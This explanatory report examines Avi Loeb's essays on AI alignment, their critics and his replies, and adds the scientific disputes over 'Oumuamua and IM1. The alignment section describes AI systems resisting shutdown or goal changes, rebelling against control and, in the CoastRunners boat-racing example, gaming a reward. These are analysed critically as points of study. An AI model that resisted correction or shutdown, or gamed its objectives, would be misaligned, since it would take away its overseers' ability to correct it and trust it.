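# Avi Loeb's writing on AI: its reception, the criticisms and his replies

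## Loeb's AI essays and who has responded to them

Avi Loeb is a Harvard astrophysicist best known to the public for arguing that some objects from outside the solar system may be alien technology. Since September 2021 he has also written roughly fifty short essays on artificial intelligence (AI), which he treats as a kind of alien mind and as humanity's offspring. Astronomers have disputed his alien claims for years. The AI essays have drawn much less argument, and much of what looks like criticism of them is about comets and meteors, or comes from people who were writing about something else.

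Loeb first had a conventional and very successful career. He earned a doctorate in plasma physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem at 24, then moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he switched to theoretical astrophysics. He joined Harvard in 1993 and received tenure three years later. He chaired the astronomy department for nine years, until 2020, and was the founding director of Harvard's Black Hole Initiative. *Avi Loeb on 'Oumuamua, Aliens, Space Archeology, Great Filters, and Superstructures* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, credits him with nearly 700 research articles and four books. His career changed course after October 2017, when astronomers saw 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object they had observed passing through the solar system. Loeb proposed that it could be a thin sail from an alien spacecraft. He now also leads the Galileo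 Project, which searches for alien artifacts near Earth.

In mid-2026 the White House picked Loeb to head the UAP Science Advisory Council, a group of outside scientists and activists who study "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the official name for UFOs. The Associated Press, in *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked* (2026), called him a "polarizing" astronomer with "splashy theories about alien visits", and the headline of CBS News' *White House UFO council will be led by Harvard professor* mentioned his "controversial alien theories". DefenseScoop's *New science advisory council forms to help US government* (2026), which got its early details from Loeb, was more neutral and gave his full title, Frank B. Baird, Jr., Professor of Science.

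The council has no budget beyond some travel expenses and no access to classified UAP material, according to Scientific American's *The White House goes all in on aliens*. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist at Arizona State University who has challenged several of Loeb's theories, told the Associated Press that Loeb's role on the council casts doubt on the whole endeavour. He said Loeb uses flawed methods to reach wild conclusions about alien life. Loeb replied that his critics lack the imagination to consider new ideas, and added that he would start by assuming that humans made the objects in question.

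All of that is about aliens. Desch did not address the legitimate question of whether a bad record on aliens should lower anyone's trust in the AI essays.

### The essays

Loeb's own running list, *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*, is the best guide to how much popular writing he has produced. It contains more than a thousand titles up to the end of April 2026. He wrote 22 essays in all of 2018 and 33 in April 2026 alone. At the recent pace, he publishes about seven more essays in the week a critic might spend on a careful reply, which may partly explain why there has been so little response. The lack of a reply is therefore very little evidence of whether a given essay is right.

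By title at least, AI is a side interest, at under five percent of the total. These are some of the main entries:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2021 | Will Autonomous AI Systems Replace Astronauts? |
| 16 November 2021 | Should We Trust Our Future AI Scientists? |
| 14 June 2022 | Could UAP Have Kinship to Our AI Systems |
| 27 March 2023 | What is the Proper Pronoun for GPT-4? |
| 31 March 2023 | Will Future AI Systems be Legally Liable? |
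| 24 April 2023 | AI Alignment Resembles Helicopter Parenting |
| 25 May 2024 | Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence? |
| 3 July 2024 | Viewing AI as Alien Intelligence |
| 6 February 2025 | The Existential Risk from Polyamory of Artificial General Intelligence |
| 30 March 2025 | Superhuman AI is Closer Than We Think, for the Wrong Reason! |
| 5 February 2026 | Life As-We-Do-Not-Know-It: AI and Alien Intelligence |
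| 30 March 2026 | Benefits of Extraterrestrial Intelligence Over AI |
| 13 April 2026 | The Alignment Problem of Universities with AI |

*AI alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Loeb's most direct comment on the field is his essay on helicopter parenting, which compares that work to raising a child. A *large language model*, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Loeb calls them connections and compares them with synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell signals to another. *Superhuman intelligence* means a system that outperforms the best humans at most mental tasks. It can be artificial or extraterrestrial, and Loeb often discusses the two together.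 In 2022, he suggested in *Our Cosmic Neighborhood*, his column for The Debrief, that if some UAP are alien AI systems, humanity's approach to building sentient AI may have triggered their appearance.

Loeb published seven essays with AI or GPT-4 in the title between 17 March and 2 May 2023, in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Around 2020 he wrote mostly for Scientific American, a magazine with editors, but it published only one of the essays that name AI in the title, in October 2021. Most of the others up to mid-2023 appeared on Medium, where anyone can publish without an editor or a referee, so any checking was left to readers and reporters.

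### The responses

Reporters do look for a second opinion when Loeb talks about UFOs. The Associated Press turned to Desch, and Scientific American turned to Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine. Shermer sits on Loeb's council and thinks the more exotic explanations are so unlikely, or so contrary to physics, that he would not bother with them. Neither man works on AI or was commenting on it.

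Coverage that does mention AI can rely heavily on Loeb's own words. A reporter in Athens sent Loeb written questions, Loeb published his answers on Medium, and IBTimes UK based its article *Are Aliens Even Real?* on them. The article led with his forecast of a "major revolution" as AI and the search for alien life both accelerate. Such an article spreads the forecast without testing it, and is not evidence that specialists take the forecast seriously.

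The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger of technology causing human extinction, has also interviewed Loeb. In March 2023 the institute published the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Its interview with Loeb came out on 9 July 2021, ten weeks before the first essay on his list with AI in the title, so it cannot be a response to the essays. The host, Lucas Perry, gave him several openings to talk about AI, but Loeb took none of them.

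Perry never asked Loeb directly about AI risk or alignment, though he did mention AI. In a discussion of Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would enclose a star to collect its energy, Perry suggested that a civilisation with artificial superintelligence would want that energy for computing, and asked why Loeb thought such projects unlikely. Loeb answered on engineering grounds, saying that a star is a clumsy nuclear reactor and that it would be better to build small ones and carry them along. Later Perry listed AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology among the existential risks of the century, but then asked about international governance and contact with aliens. Loeb talked about global cooperation and Covid-19. Asked about a scientific body to advise on global catastrophes, he brought up pandemics, solar storms and asteroids. He thought civilisations most likely destroy themselves,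 and gave ours perhaps a few more centuries, but his examples were climate change and the atomic bomb.

Loeb himself raised AI twice in the conversation. He said that alien equipment might survive for billions of years if an AI operated it. He also described a way to test moral rules by computer, which was the closest the conversation came to alignment. A programmer would simulate a large population in which each person has an algorithm for reacting to their surroundings, with some randomness and emotion included. The programmer would then add moral principles and compare the resulting societies. Loeb said an AI could, in principle, take on this task and find the best code for people to live by.

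Perry noticed that the simulation can show what a rule leads to, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as good, which is itself a moral assumption. Loeb's criterion was the longevity of the human species. Perry objected that some long futures are worse than others, and Loeb replied that happiness could be a secondary condition. Neither man was discussing how to set goals for an AI, but alignment researchers know this difficulty well. The choice of target matters more when the optimiser is powerful, and a miserable but stable society would score very highly on a target like "last as long as possible". This is an objection to Loeb's proposal about morality, and it applies to his AI essays only where they rely on the same kind of target.

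The historian Rebecca Charbonneau (2024) has made the most developed argument that bears on Loeb's AI writing. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, an article for the magazine Physics Today, she argued that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) tend to reflect the hopes and fears of the searchers' own era. Her evidence is mostly from the Cold War. The astronomer Frank Drake presented his equation for the number of detectable civilisations in 1961, less than a year before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and its last variable is how long a civilisation survives. At a US–Soviet conference ten years later, the astronomer James Elliot proposed exploding the two countries' combined nuclear arsenals far from Earth, so that aliens might notice the X-rays. The searches changed as the worries did, and now that climate change and pollution are the concern, astronomers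 discuss looking for industrial pollutants in the atmospheres of distant planets.

Loeb did not invent the pairing of aliens and AI, which is much older than ChatGPT. Charbonneau quotes the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might be a crisis that a civilisation does not survive. The former NASA chief historian Steven Dick later coined the phrase "postbiological universe" for a cosmos in which most intelligence is no longer biological.

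Charbonneau mentions Loeb only briefly. She cites his claim that metal spheres from the Pacific seafloor might come from an alien spacecraft, and his remark to the New York Times that the object was "most likely a technological gadget with artificial intelligence". She notes that the claims have come under scrutiny. But she concedes that many SETI scientists also think AI is what they are most likely to find, which considerably weakens this as a criticism of Loeb in particular. One is Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, who reasons that humans developed AI so soon after radio that any aliens we meet have probably done the same. Charbonneau does not discuss Loeb's AI essays, so applying her argument to them is reasonable but goes beyond what she wrote.

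An idea that grows out of anxiety can still be true, so projection alone doesn't refute it. Charbonneau's stronger argument is that we know of exactly one technological society and have no idea how others develop. Loeb could answer with the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place and time are nothing special, which he relied on in the Future of Life Institute interview. If humanity is typical, its history is some evidence about other civilisations. But he also warned in that interview that estimates of how often civilisations arise or destroy themselves tend to assume beings like us, and that real aliens might be shockingly different. He advised searching for them instead of making predictions. That is very close to Charbonneau's point, and it is hard to reconcile with confident forecasts about what alien minds will be made of.

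On 13 September 2026, Loeb published an essay calling for a search for extraterrestrial artificial intelligence, or SETAI. Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026), an article on a Brazilian UFO site, reported that he started from that month's AI news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left the AI company Anthropic with a warning about the race towards systems that can improve themselves, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing the most advanced development. Loeb extended this to other planets, reasoning that if a species builds machines smarter than itself soon after it invents radio, its biological phase is very short in astronomical terms, and most advanced civilisations would consist of machines for most of their existence. That could also help explain why nobody has heard from them, since the machines may soon stop producing the kinds of signals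 astronomers listen for.

Loeb makes a fair criticism of traditional SETI. Astronomers listen for narrow-band radio partly because humans use radio, and he argues that an advanced AI might have no curiosity about us and no wish to talk. But his alternative projects a new worry on Earth onto the whole galaxy within days of the headlines, a habit Charbonneau had described two years earlier. Coxon and Amodei were also warning only about what might happen here. Their warnings do not establish that machines will take over from people on Earth, let alone that this usually happens elsewhere.

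Portal Vigília took the proposal seriously and checked that the Coxon and Amodei episodes were real. It objected to the most speculative part of the essay, where Loeb suggests that alien machines might use quantum phenomena, gravitational waves or even dark matter to compute or communicate. The site pointed out that there is no evidence that such technologies are possible, let alone that anyone is using them.

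## Should AI be raised like a child? Loeb's argument and the objections

Loeb set out his main argument about AI alignment in the helicopter-parenting essay of April 2023, about a month after the open letter calling for a pause. It also ran as The Debrief's *Is AI Alignment Research Akin to “Helicopter Parenting”?*. A helicopter parent hovers over a child and never lets it make its own decisions. Loeb thinks people who want permanent control over AI are making the same mistake, and that it won't work. His argument goes roughly like this:

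1. GPT-4 has about 100 trillion connections, within a factor of six of the number of synapses in the human brain.
2. Any intelligent system that is too complex for observers to predict easily will appear to have free will.
3. People should therefore treat future versions of GPT-4 with the respect they give other humans.
4. Intelligent systems tend to rebel when someone suppresses their freedom, so trying to dominate sentient AI is a lost battle.
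5. It would be better to persuade AI systems to behave well, using guidance, laws, rewards and punishments.
6. A moratorium on training would not help, because the work is cheap and useful enough to continue anyway, if necessary in classified government programmes.

He adds that he is as proud of humanity's technological children as of his two daughters. The work relevant to these steps was not written in response to Loeb, so most of what follows applies it to his essay.

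### The 100 trillion connections

GPT-4 almost certainly does not have 100 trillion connections. The number was an old rumour, repeated in 2021 by Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, who said that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, whose writer had helped to spread the claim, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon denied it in an online question session. The writer published a correction in April 2022, a year before Loeb's essay.

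The rumour was still circulating in January 2023, when a viral tweet compared GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion. Futurism reported that Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the accompanying chart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, it kept the model's size secret, which it had not done with earlier models. The Decoder cited a report by the news site Semafor that the true number was one trillion.

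Loeb's ratio implies that the brain has about 600 trillion synapses. With one trillion parameters, Semafor's figure, GPT-4 would fall short of that by a factor of 600, not six. It would also be about six times as large as GPT-3. If models kept growing at that rate, they would match the brain's synapse count in one generation by Loeb's number and in three to four generations by Semafor's. GPT-4 came a little under three years after GPT-3, so that would happen around 2026 by Loeb's number and around 2033 by Semafor's.

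Parameter count is a poor guide even to a model's ability. The Decoder pointed out that smaller models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA could keep up with larger ones because of more efficient design or more training data. If a model can improve while its parameter count falls, nothing in particular has to happen when the count passes the brain's. Loeb could reply that seven years hardly matter, since he was talking about future versions of GPT-4, and I think that would be fair if the count measured something important.

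A parameter is also very different from a synapse. In a model like GPT-4, parameters stay fixed after training, while a synapse is a living structure whose strength keeps changing and whose effect depends on the chemistry around it. Nobody knows how many parameters one synapse is worth. Loeb stressed the difference in hardware in a later essay for The Debrief, *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?* He wrote that the brain runs on tens of watts and AI systems on gigawatts, and that a signal moving at the speed of light would travel 150 kilometres in the half-millisecond a chemical signal takes to pass between nerve cells. He gave these differences as his reason for calling AI alien, but if the parts differ that much, having equal numbers of them tells us very little.

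Using synapse counts to decide how much freedom someone should have gives odd results even among humans. A two-year-old has considerably more synapses than an adult, because the brain prunes them as it matures, so by this measure toddlers should have more freedom than their parents.

### Free will and the weather

Loeb claims only that unpredictable systems *appear* to have free will, which is probably true of how people react to them. The step from there to respect is harder to justify, because the weather is hard to predict too. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Stephen Wolfram accepts that the weather in a sense "has a mind of its own", because it carries out sophisticated computations, but he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to those computations.

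Loeb could answer that he wrote about *intelligent* systems, and a storm isn't one. But then the reason for respect is intelligence, or something that comes with it, not unpredictability. Unpredictability is a strange reason to respect something anyway, since a reliably kind friend deserves no less respect than an unpredictable one.

Loeb had a more interesting idea in November 2021. In *Our Future May Be Better with AI-Scientists* (Loeb, 2021), he observed that if people had an equation that forecast their future, they would act differently and prove it wrong. Electrons and storms can't do that, so this version of the test excludes the weather. But it is far too easy to pass. A program of three or four lines can read a prediction of its own output and print something else, and nobody would want to give that program rights.

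According to Science Times' *Harvard Professor Says We Might Encounter Superhuman Intelligence on Earth* (2024), Loeb was by then claiming that actual consciousness and free will, not just the appearance of them, emerge once a cognitive system passes a certain degree of complexity. He said AI will provide a way to test this theory. Curiosmos later quoted him as expecting both qualities once AI systems have more parameters than the human brain.

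That would be a real test only if someone had a way to detect consciousness that did not rely on complexity or unpredictability. Otherwise the theory can hardly fail, because larger systems are usually harder to predict. If unpredictability is the sign of free will, they will usually show that sign whether or not they have free will.

### Would a suppressed AI rebel?

Loeb's evidence for this premise comes from human history, so it covers only human rebels. People dislike domination for reasons that long predate any attempt to educate them. An AI system has whatever dispositions its training produced, which might include a hatred of control or complete indifference to it.

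The main reason to doubt the comparison with a child is that children are born with a capacity for sympathy, a wish for approval and a fear of punishment, which parents can work with. An AI developer starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the system scores well on some measure. The system learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developer wanted.

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it outscored human players. The program was not rebelling, and giving it more freedom would not have helped.

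Loeb's best reply is that a language model is much more like a child than a boat-racing program is. He describes AI systems as made in the image of humans through the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A model that has read a large part of what people have written probably does pick up many human habits. These may even include resenting masters, which would support his premise. But a model can write like a considerate person without being one, and developers usually train it further with rewards, which brings back the problem with the boat-racing program. The reply also fits badly with his later view that AI is alien, because the more alien it is, the less we can learn from human history about what it will do.

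A capable AI might still resist control without resenting it. Most goals are harder to achieve once a system has been switched off or given different goals, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent both. Loeb would then be right that the system resists, but his remedy would not follow. Respect can win over a person who resents being pushed around, but it does much less when a system's goal conflicts with what people want.

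Near the top of his essay, Loeb quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who saw this problem in a 1960 article in Science. Wiener considered machines that act too fast for people to step in, and warned that we "had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really desire. The danger he described comes from a machine doing exactly what its makers set it to do, but Loeb spends most of the rest of his essay on the danger from an unhappy machine.

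### Laws, rewards and rights

Laws work on people partly because people have something to lose and no single person can overpower everyone else. It isn't obvious what would restrain AI in the same way. A fine would not deter a system that owns nothing, and prison would do little to deter one that can run as many copies. Loeb calls for carrots and sticks but does not say what they would be.

Loeb wants the law to hold AI systems responsible as soon as they develop abilities beyond those their manufacturers gave them, in the way that children outgrow their parents' custody. If this frees manufacturers from liability, as a child's coming of age frees its parents, companies would escape responsibility for the abilities they failed to foresee and would have less reason to look for them.

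Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make a much more careful argument for AI rights. They assume that some advanced AIs will have goals that people do not share. Humans and AIs may then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI that expects years of profitable trade with humans has something to lose by fighting them.

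This argument reaches a conclusion much like Loeb's without relying on synapse counts or free will, and it works even if the AI is not conscious. But it depends on the AI continuing to need something from people. A system that could do everything better by itself would gain little from trade, and property would give a hostile system more resources to use against people. Loeb's version is too vague for objections this specific.

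Another argument for relaxing control over AI doesn't depend on the risk of rebellion. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans aligned with ants, as an analogy for AI aligned with humans. In one version, the humans never develop science, nor presumably many other things we value. Similarly, a perfectly obedient AI might never achieve things we can't imagine. I find this a more persuasive reason to think permanent control could have drawbacks than the warning about slave revolts. However, the ants might reasonably prefer the obedient humans, since free humans pour concrete over ant nests without a thought.

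### Does he ignore alignment research?

The charge is about half right. Besides Wiener and Turing, the parenting essay refers to Plato's cave and Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if they are common. It cites no technical papers on alignment from the six decades after Wiener. Loeb does not discuss how a system can learn the wrong goal or how anyone could check what it has learned, though his analogy depends on both questions.

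But Loeb describes the field accurately. He mentions human feedback, AI that helps people evaluate other AI, and AI that does alignment research, the three parts of a plan OpenAI published in August 2022. He also endorses this work, although the title alone suggests he opposes it. His own recommendations include guidance through alignment research and retraining "harmful outliers".

Retraining is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, though. No decent society rewires an adult's brain because the adult behaves badly. If future AI systems deserve the same respect as humans, retraining them against their will is unacceptable. Loeb wants both to give them that respect and to retrain them, and most of his disagreement with the people he calls helicopter parents depends on which one he would give up.

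### The case against a pause

The disagreement about a pause is more practical. Six days after the open letter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that a pause was not enough and that the whole enterprise should stop. Charbonneau noted that Yudkowsky compared building superhuman AI to meeting an advanced alien civilisation. Loeb uses much the same comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion, treating the strangeness of the new mind as a reason to be a good host rather than a reason not to build it.

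Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose position has stayed very close to his. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that the institute's research scientists believe smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Parenting allows for mistakes because a badly behaved teenager usually can't do permanent harm to everyone else. If MIRI is right, the first serious mistake with AI could leave no chance to recover, so letting it grow up and seeing what happens is terrible advice.

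Loeb's objection to a pause does not depend on the analogy. He argues that a public pause would push the work into secret programmes, and that AI differs from nuclear weapons because nobody needs rare materials to build it. The worry about secrecy is serious, since a pause that no one can verify might give the lead to whoever cheats. His claim that the barriers are low is much weaker. In his essay on alien intelligence in The Debrief, Loeb wrote that AI systems consume gigawatts and that a shortage of electricity will probably halt their exponential growth within a decade or two. A project that needs as much power as a city is expensive and hard to hide. That makes a pause on the largest systems easier to enforce than he suggests, though it would do little about small ones.

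### From equal partners to lipstick on a pig

Loeb has not held to the parenting view consistently. In July 2021, he described AI as an ally in Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*. He thought people might need their own AI to interpret alien AI, as parents need their children to explain the internet, and he hoped that ours would outsmart the aliens'. He went further that October in Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the future belonged to AI and that people should feel no nostalgia for their own phase of evolution. He wrote that AI systems could carry human consciousness and promote human goals in space as if they were our children. He added that caution would be necessary once AI could outsmart us, which he thought was perhaps decades away.

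The parenting essay of April 2023 described AI systems as "equal partners in human society". A year later Loeb was more nervous. The Debrief's *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence?* ends by advising humans to make sure they are not on the menu of either. By 2025, Curiosmos was quoting him as saying that it was essential for humans "to maintain superiority".

Early in 2026, Loeb wrote that people around him were losing their cognitive abilities through excessive use of chatbots, much as people lose muscle when they take public transport instead of walking. In one of the few direct criticisms of Loeb's AI writing, Wilkins objected to this analogy in *Harvard Professor Says AI Users Are Losing Cognitive Abilities*, arguing that people who use public transport walk a great deal and that drivers would have made a better example. Wilkins otherwise thought the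 concern was justified, and cited a 2025 study by the researcher Michael Gerlich, who found that frequent use of AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

His view of AI as a scientist has changed just as much. In the November 2021 essay, he wrote that AI scientists would be free of human prejudice and might conclude that 'Oumuamua resembled an artificial object. Late in 2025 he was annoyed with the comet experts who said that 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object, must be a familiar kind of comet. In *The scientific case for the existence of intelligent alien life*, he complained that they behaved like AI systems, which can only reflect the data that trained them. Both comparisons were unfavorable to astronomers who disagreed with him.

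Some of this is easy to reconcile, because the parenting essay is mostly about future systems, while the 2026 complaint is about what today's chatbots do to people who rely on them. Anyone who wrote about AI through these years should also have changed their mind about something. Loeb has been consistent on at least one point, that machines should do the dangerous travelling. He asked whether AI would replace astronauts in September 2021, and an April 2026 title on his list proposes sending AI astronauts to the Moon in place of humans.

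Equal partnership and permanent human superiority are much harder to reconcile. Loeb has also made two uses of the same insult, and both damage the parenting argument. In 2026 he wrote that regarding AI as similar to the beauty of the human mind is like putting lipstick on a pig, yet that similarity was his reason for giving AI human respect. He had already used the phrase in the essay on alien intelligence, where he suggested that it might also describe efforts to align AI with humans in the long run. If so, the guidance and retraining he recommended in 2023 are cosmetic too, and his plan has to rely almost entirely on laws and rewards that he has not described.

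## The disputes over 'Oumuamua and IM1, and what they say about his AI claims

Most scientists who distrust Loeb do so because of his claims about three objects from space, not his writing on AI. How much those disputes should count against his AI essays depends on the details of each, and Loeb fared better in some than his reputation suggests.

### 'Oumuamua

'Oumuamua was already leaving the solar system when astronomers noticed it. *The Natural History of 'Oumuamua* ('Oumuamua ISSI Team, 2019), a review by 14 scientists from several countries, reports that it faded by a factor of 100 within a month. Its brightness varied by more than a factor of ten as it tumbled, so it was probably very long or very flat.

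Its path was stranger. Something besides gravity was pushing it away from the Sun. Comets get a push like this from gas that escapes as their ice warms, but nobody saw any gas or dust coming off 'Oumuamua. Wright and Desch (2023), in *'Oumuamua*, an article they wrote with the planetary scientist Sean Raymond, put the push at about a thousandth of the Sun's gravity, ten times the typical figure for a comet. (Jason Wright is an astronomer at Penn State who searches for alien technology himself.)

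Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, proposed that sunlight was pushing the object. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, light presses on each square metre with a force of about 4.6 millionths of a newton. 'Oumuamua's extra acceleration, scaled to the same distance, was about 4.9 millionths of a metre per second squared. Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a mass of a little under a kilogram per square metre. A sheet with that mass would be 0.3 to 0.9 millimetres thick if its material were between one and three times as dense as water.

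The arithmetic is fine, but it only shows what 'Oumuamua must be like if sunlight pushed it. Bialy and Loeb allowed that an unknown natural process might produce such an object. They also suggested that it could be a discarded light sail or, in a "more exotic scenario", a working probe that aliens had sent here on purpose.

The ISSI team's main objection was that a sail has to keep facing the Sun to get the push, while the changes in brightness require it to keep turning as seen from Earth. Nobody had found an orientation that allowed both. The team also corrected a claim that 'Oumuamua must be at least ten times shinier than asteroids, because the Spitzer Space Telescope's failure to detect it was compatible with a surface reflecting anything from 1 to 50 percent of light. Loeb had also argued that natural processes could not produce enough such objects. The team showed that the expected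 number changes by many orders of magnitude with the assumed mix of sizes, which can't be determined from a single object. But they admitted that no natural model yet explained 'Oumuamua's extreme shape.

Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects*, then worked out how a thin, tumbling sail would behave. Sunlight would push it noticeably sideways as well as outwards, and it would vanish from view whenever it turned edge-on. Astronomers saw neither effect. Wright and Desch reported Zhou's estimate that there was only a 1.5 percent chance of never catching such a sheet edge-on. A curved or crumpled sail might fit the observations better, but Loeb had not supplied a detailed model of one.

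Loeb replied in *On the Possibility of an Artificial Origin for 'Oumuamua* (2021) that every natural explanation required a kind of object nobody had seen. This was a reasonable objection to icebergs of pure hydrogen and to Desch's own theory of nitrogen ice chipped off a distant Pluto-like planet, but it applies equally to alien light sails. *Space Ice* (2023), a blog post on the dispute, makes the related point that weaknesses in the natural theories are not evidence for a spacecraft.

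Bergner and Seligman offered a less exotic explanation in *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice* (March 2023). As an ordinary icy body travelled between the stars, cosmic rays would have split some of its water, leaving hydrogen trapped in the ice. As the Sun warmed it to between roughly 15 and 140 kelvin, the ice would change structure and release the hydrogen. The instruments that observed 'Oumuamua could not have detected hydrogen, which would explain why no gas was seen. The model needs three or four hydrogen molecules for every ten of water, and heat that typically reaches a few metres into the ice. Bergner and Seligman acknowledged that the model was simple and that the lack of dust was still a problem. Seligman was less careful when he told Vice that the result "closes the book" on the debate.

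Hoang and Loeb (2023), in *Implications of evaporative cooling by H2 for 1I/'Oumuamua*, pointed out that the model in which escaping hydrogen pushed 'Oumuamua had left out the heat that the gas carries away. When they included it, the calculated surface temperature fell by a factor of nine. The layer of ice warm enough to shift and release its hydrogen became five to nine times thinner, leaving too little gas to propel 'Oumuamua.

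This is a legitimate technical objection, and Loeb was not the only one with doubts. Nature published another scientist's critique of the hydrogen model later that year, along with a reply. Hoang and Loeb called their estimate conservative, but their calculation probably overstates the cooling effect because it holds the share of hydrogen at the surface fixed, so the cooling never stops for lack of hydrogen.

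Even if the hydrogen model had a fatal flaw, that would not be evidence that 'Oumuamua was a light sail. Wright and Desch cite six small asteroids, announced in February 2023, that also accelerate without visible gas or dust. These "dark comets" badly weaken the idea that acceleration without a tail requires technology, though they don't establish what accelerated 'Oumuamua.

### IM1

In 2019 Loeb and Amir Siraj, then a Harvard undergraduate, found a very fast fireball in a NASA catalogue. US government sensors had recorded it near Papua New Guinea on 8 January 2014, travelling at 45 kilometres per second. According to Centauri Dreams' *CNEOS 2014-01-08* (2022), Loeb put its speed outside the solar system at nearly 60 kilometres per second, which is far too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it.

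The Astrophysical Journal initially rejected their paper. It accepted the paper in November 2022, months after a US Space Command memo backed the speed, according to The New York Times' *Scientist's deep dive for alien life leaves his peers dubious* (2023). *Peak-Brightness Localization of the CNEOS 2014-01-08 (IM1) Fireball* (2024) gives the military's confidence in the interstellar origin as 99.999 percent.

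Peter Brown, a meteor physicist at Western University in Ontario, did not think the memo was enough. He told The New York Times that he had compared 17 objects in the same catalogue with measurements from other instruments and found that the catalogue often had the speed or direction wrong, with larger speed errors for faster objects. If IM1 had really been moving at about 20 kilometres per second, its brightness would fit the standard models better and it could have come from inside the solar system.

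Loeb answered that when a model disagrees with the data, a physicist should revise the model. That is a good rule when the data are sound, but Brown had also checked the catalogue against other data, and it had matched them poorly. Loeb added that the people who run the sensors are responsible for national security and "know what they are doing". Neither he nor his critics had access to the raw readings, so nobody outside the government could check the 99.999 percent figure.

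*Interstellar Objects and Exocomets* (2023), a review chapter, is fairer to Loeb than most of his critics are. It says that the satellite data appear to support an interstellar origin, but that this is in tension with ground surveys. Those surveys allow for perhaps one interstellar meteor in 80,000, compared with one in about 900 for the government catalogue. At the ground rate, a catalogue of 900 fireballs would have only about a 1 percent chance of containing even one. Ground surveys mostly detect much smaller meteors, so the rates need not match. Still, one bad measurement in 900 is easy to believe, and the most extreme entry in a catalogue is quite likely to be an error. Researchers were still studying the reliability of the catalogue's speeds in September 2026, the date of *Calibration of CNEOS Fireball Velocities and the Robustness of Nominally Hyperbolic Events* (2026).

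In June 2023, Loeb searched for the remains of IM1 on an expedition that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, funded with $1.5 million. The team dragged a 200-kilogram sled covered in magnets over the seabed and recovered about 850 small beads and shards, according to *Chemical Classification of Spherules Recovered From The Pacific Ocean Site* (2024). The sled covered about 0.06 square kilometres. Michigan Public (2022) had reported a planned search area of nearly 40 square miles, more than a thousand times as large.

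Desch argued that a meteor moving that fast would have burned up almost completely, leaving at most a milligram scattered over tens of square kilometres. If that milligram fell evenly over just 20 square kilometres, the strip the sled covered would have held about 0.003 milligrams. A solid iron bead 0.3 millimetres across weighs about 0.1 milligrams, so on Desch's estimate a single typical find would weigh more than all the meteor material the team could have expected to collect.

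Together, Desch's and Brown's criticisms create a problem for Loeb, because a fast meteor would have left almost nothing to find and a slow one need not be interstellar. Loeb's answer is that IM1 was unusually strong. AlterNet's *Harvard astrophysics professor claims he found ET tech inside a meteor* quotes him calling it tougher than any space rock NASA had catalogued. But air pressure on a meteor rises with the square of its speed. If IM1's true speed was 20 kilometres per second instead of 45, the pressure was about a fifth as great, and much of the evidence for unusual strength disappears.

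One outsider, the marine geophysicist Maurice Tivey, had mapped that part of the seabed. He told The New York Times that iron beads were uncommon there and that he thought Loeb had found pieces of the fireball. Other explanations for the beads include volcanoes, ordinary meteorites and wartime debris. The physicist Patricio Gallardo argued that some of the beads, which are rich in beryllium, lanthanum and uranium, matched the chemistry of coal ash, which steamships once dumped at sea. Loeb replied that a comparison across dozens of elements ruled out coal ash. Even if he is right, that does not show that the beads came from another star.

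The best-known objection is that a seismic signal Loeb's team used to help narrow down where the meteor fell may have come from a truck. Fernando, Mialle and colleagues (2024), in *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'*, concluded that one reported signal looked like local traffic and that the other was indistinguishable from background noise. They used sound sensors in Australia and Palau, built to detect nuclear tests, and got a best-fit location about 170 kilometres from the reported one. Fernando told Defector that the expedition had been "looking in the wrong place".

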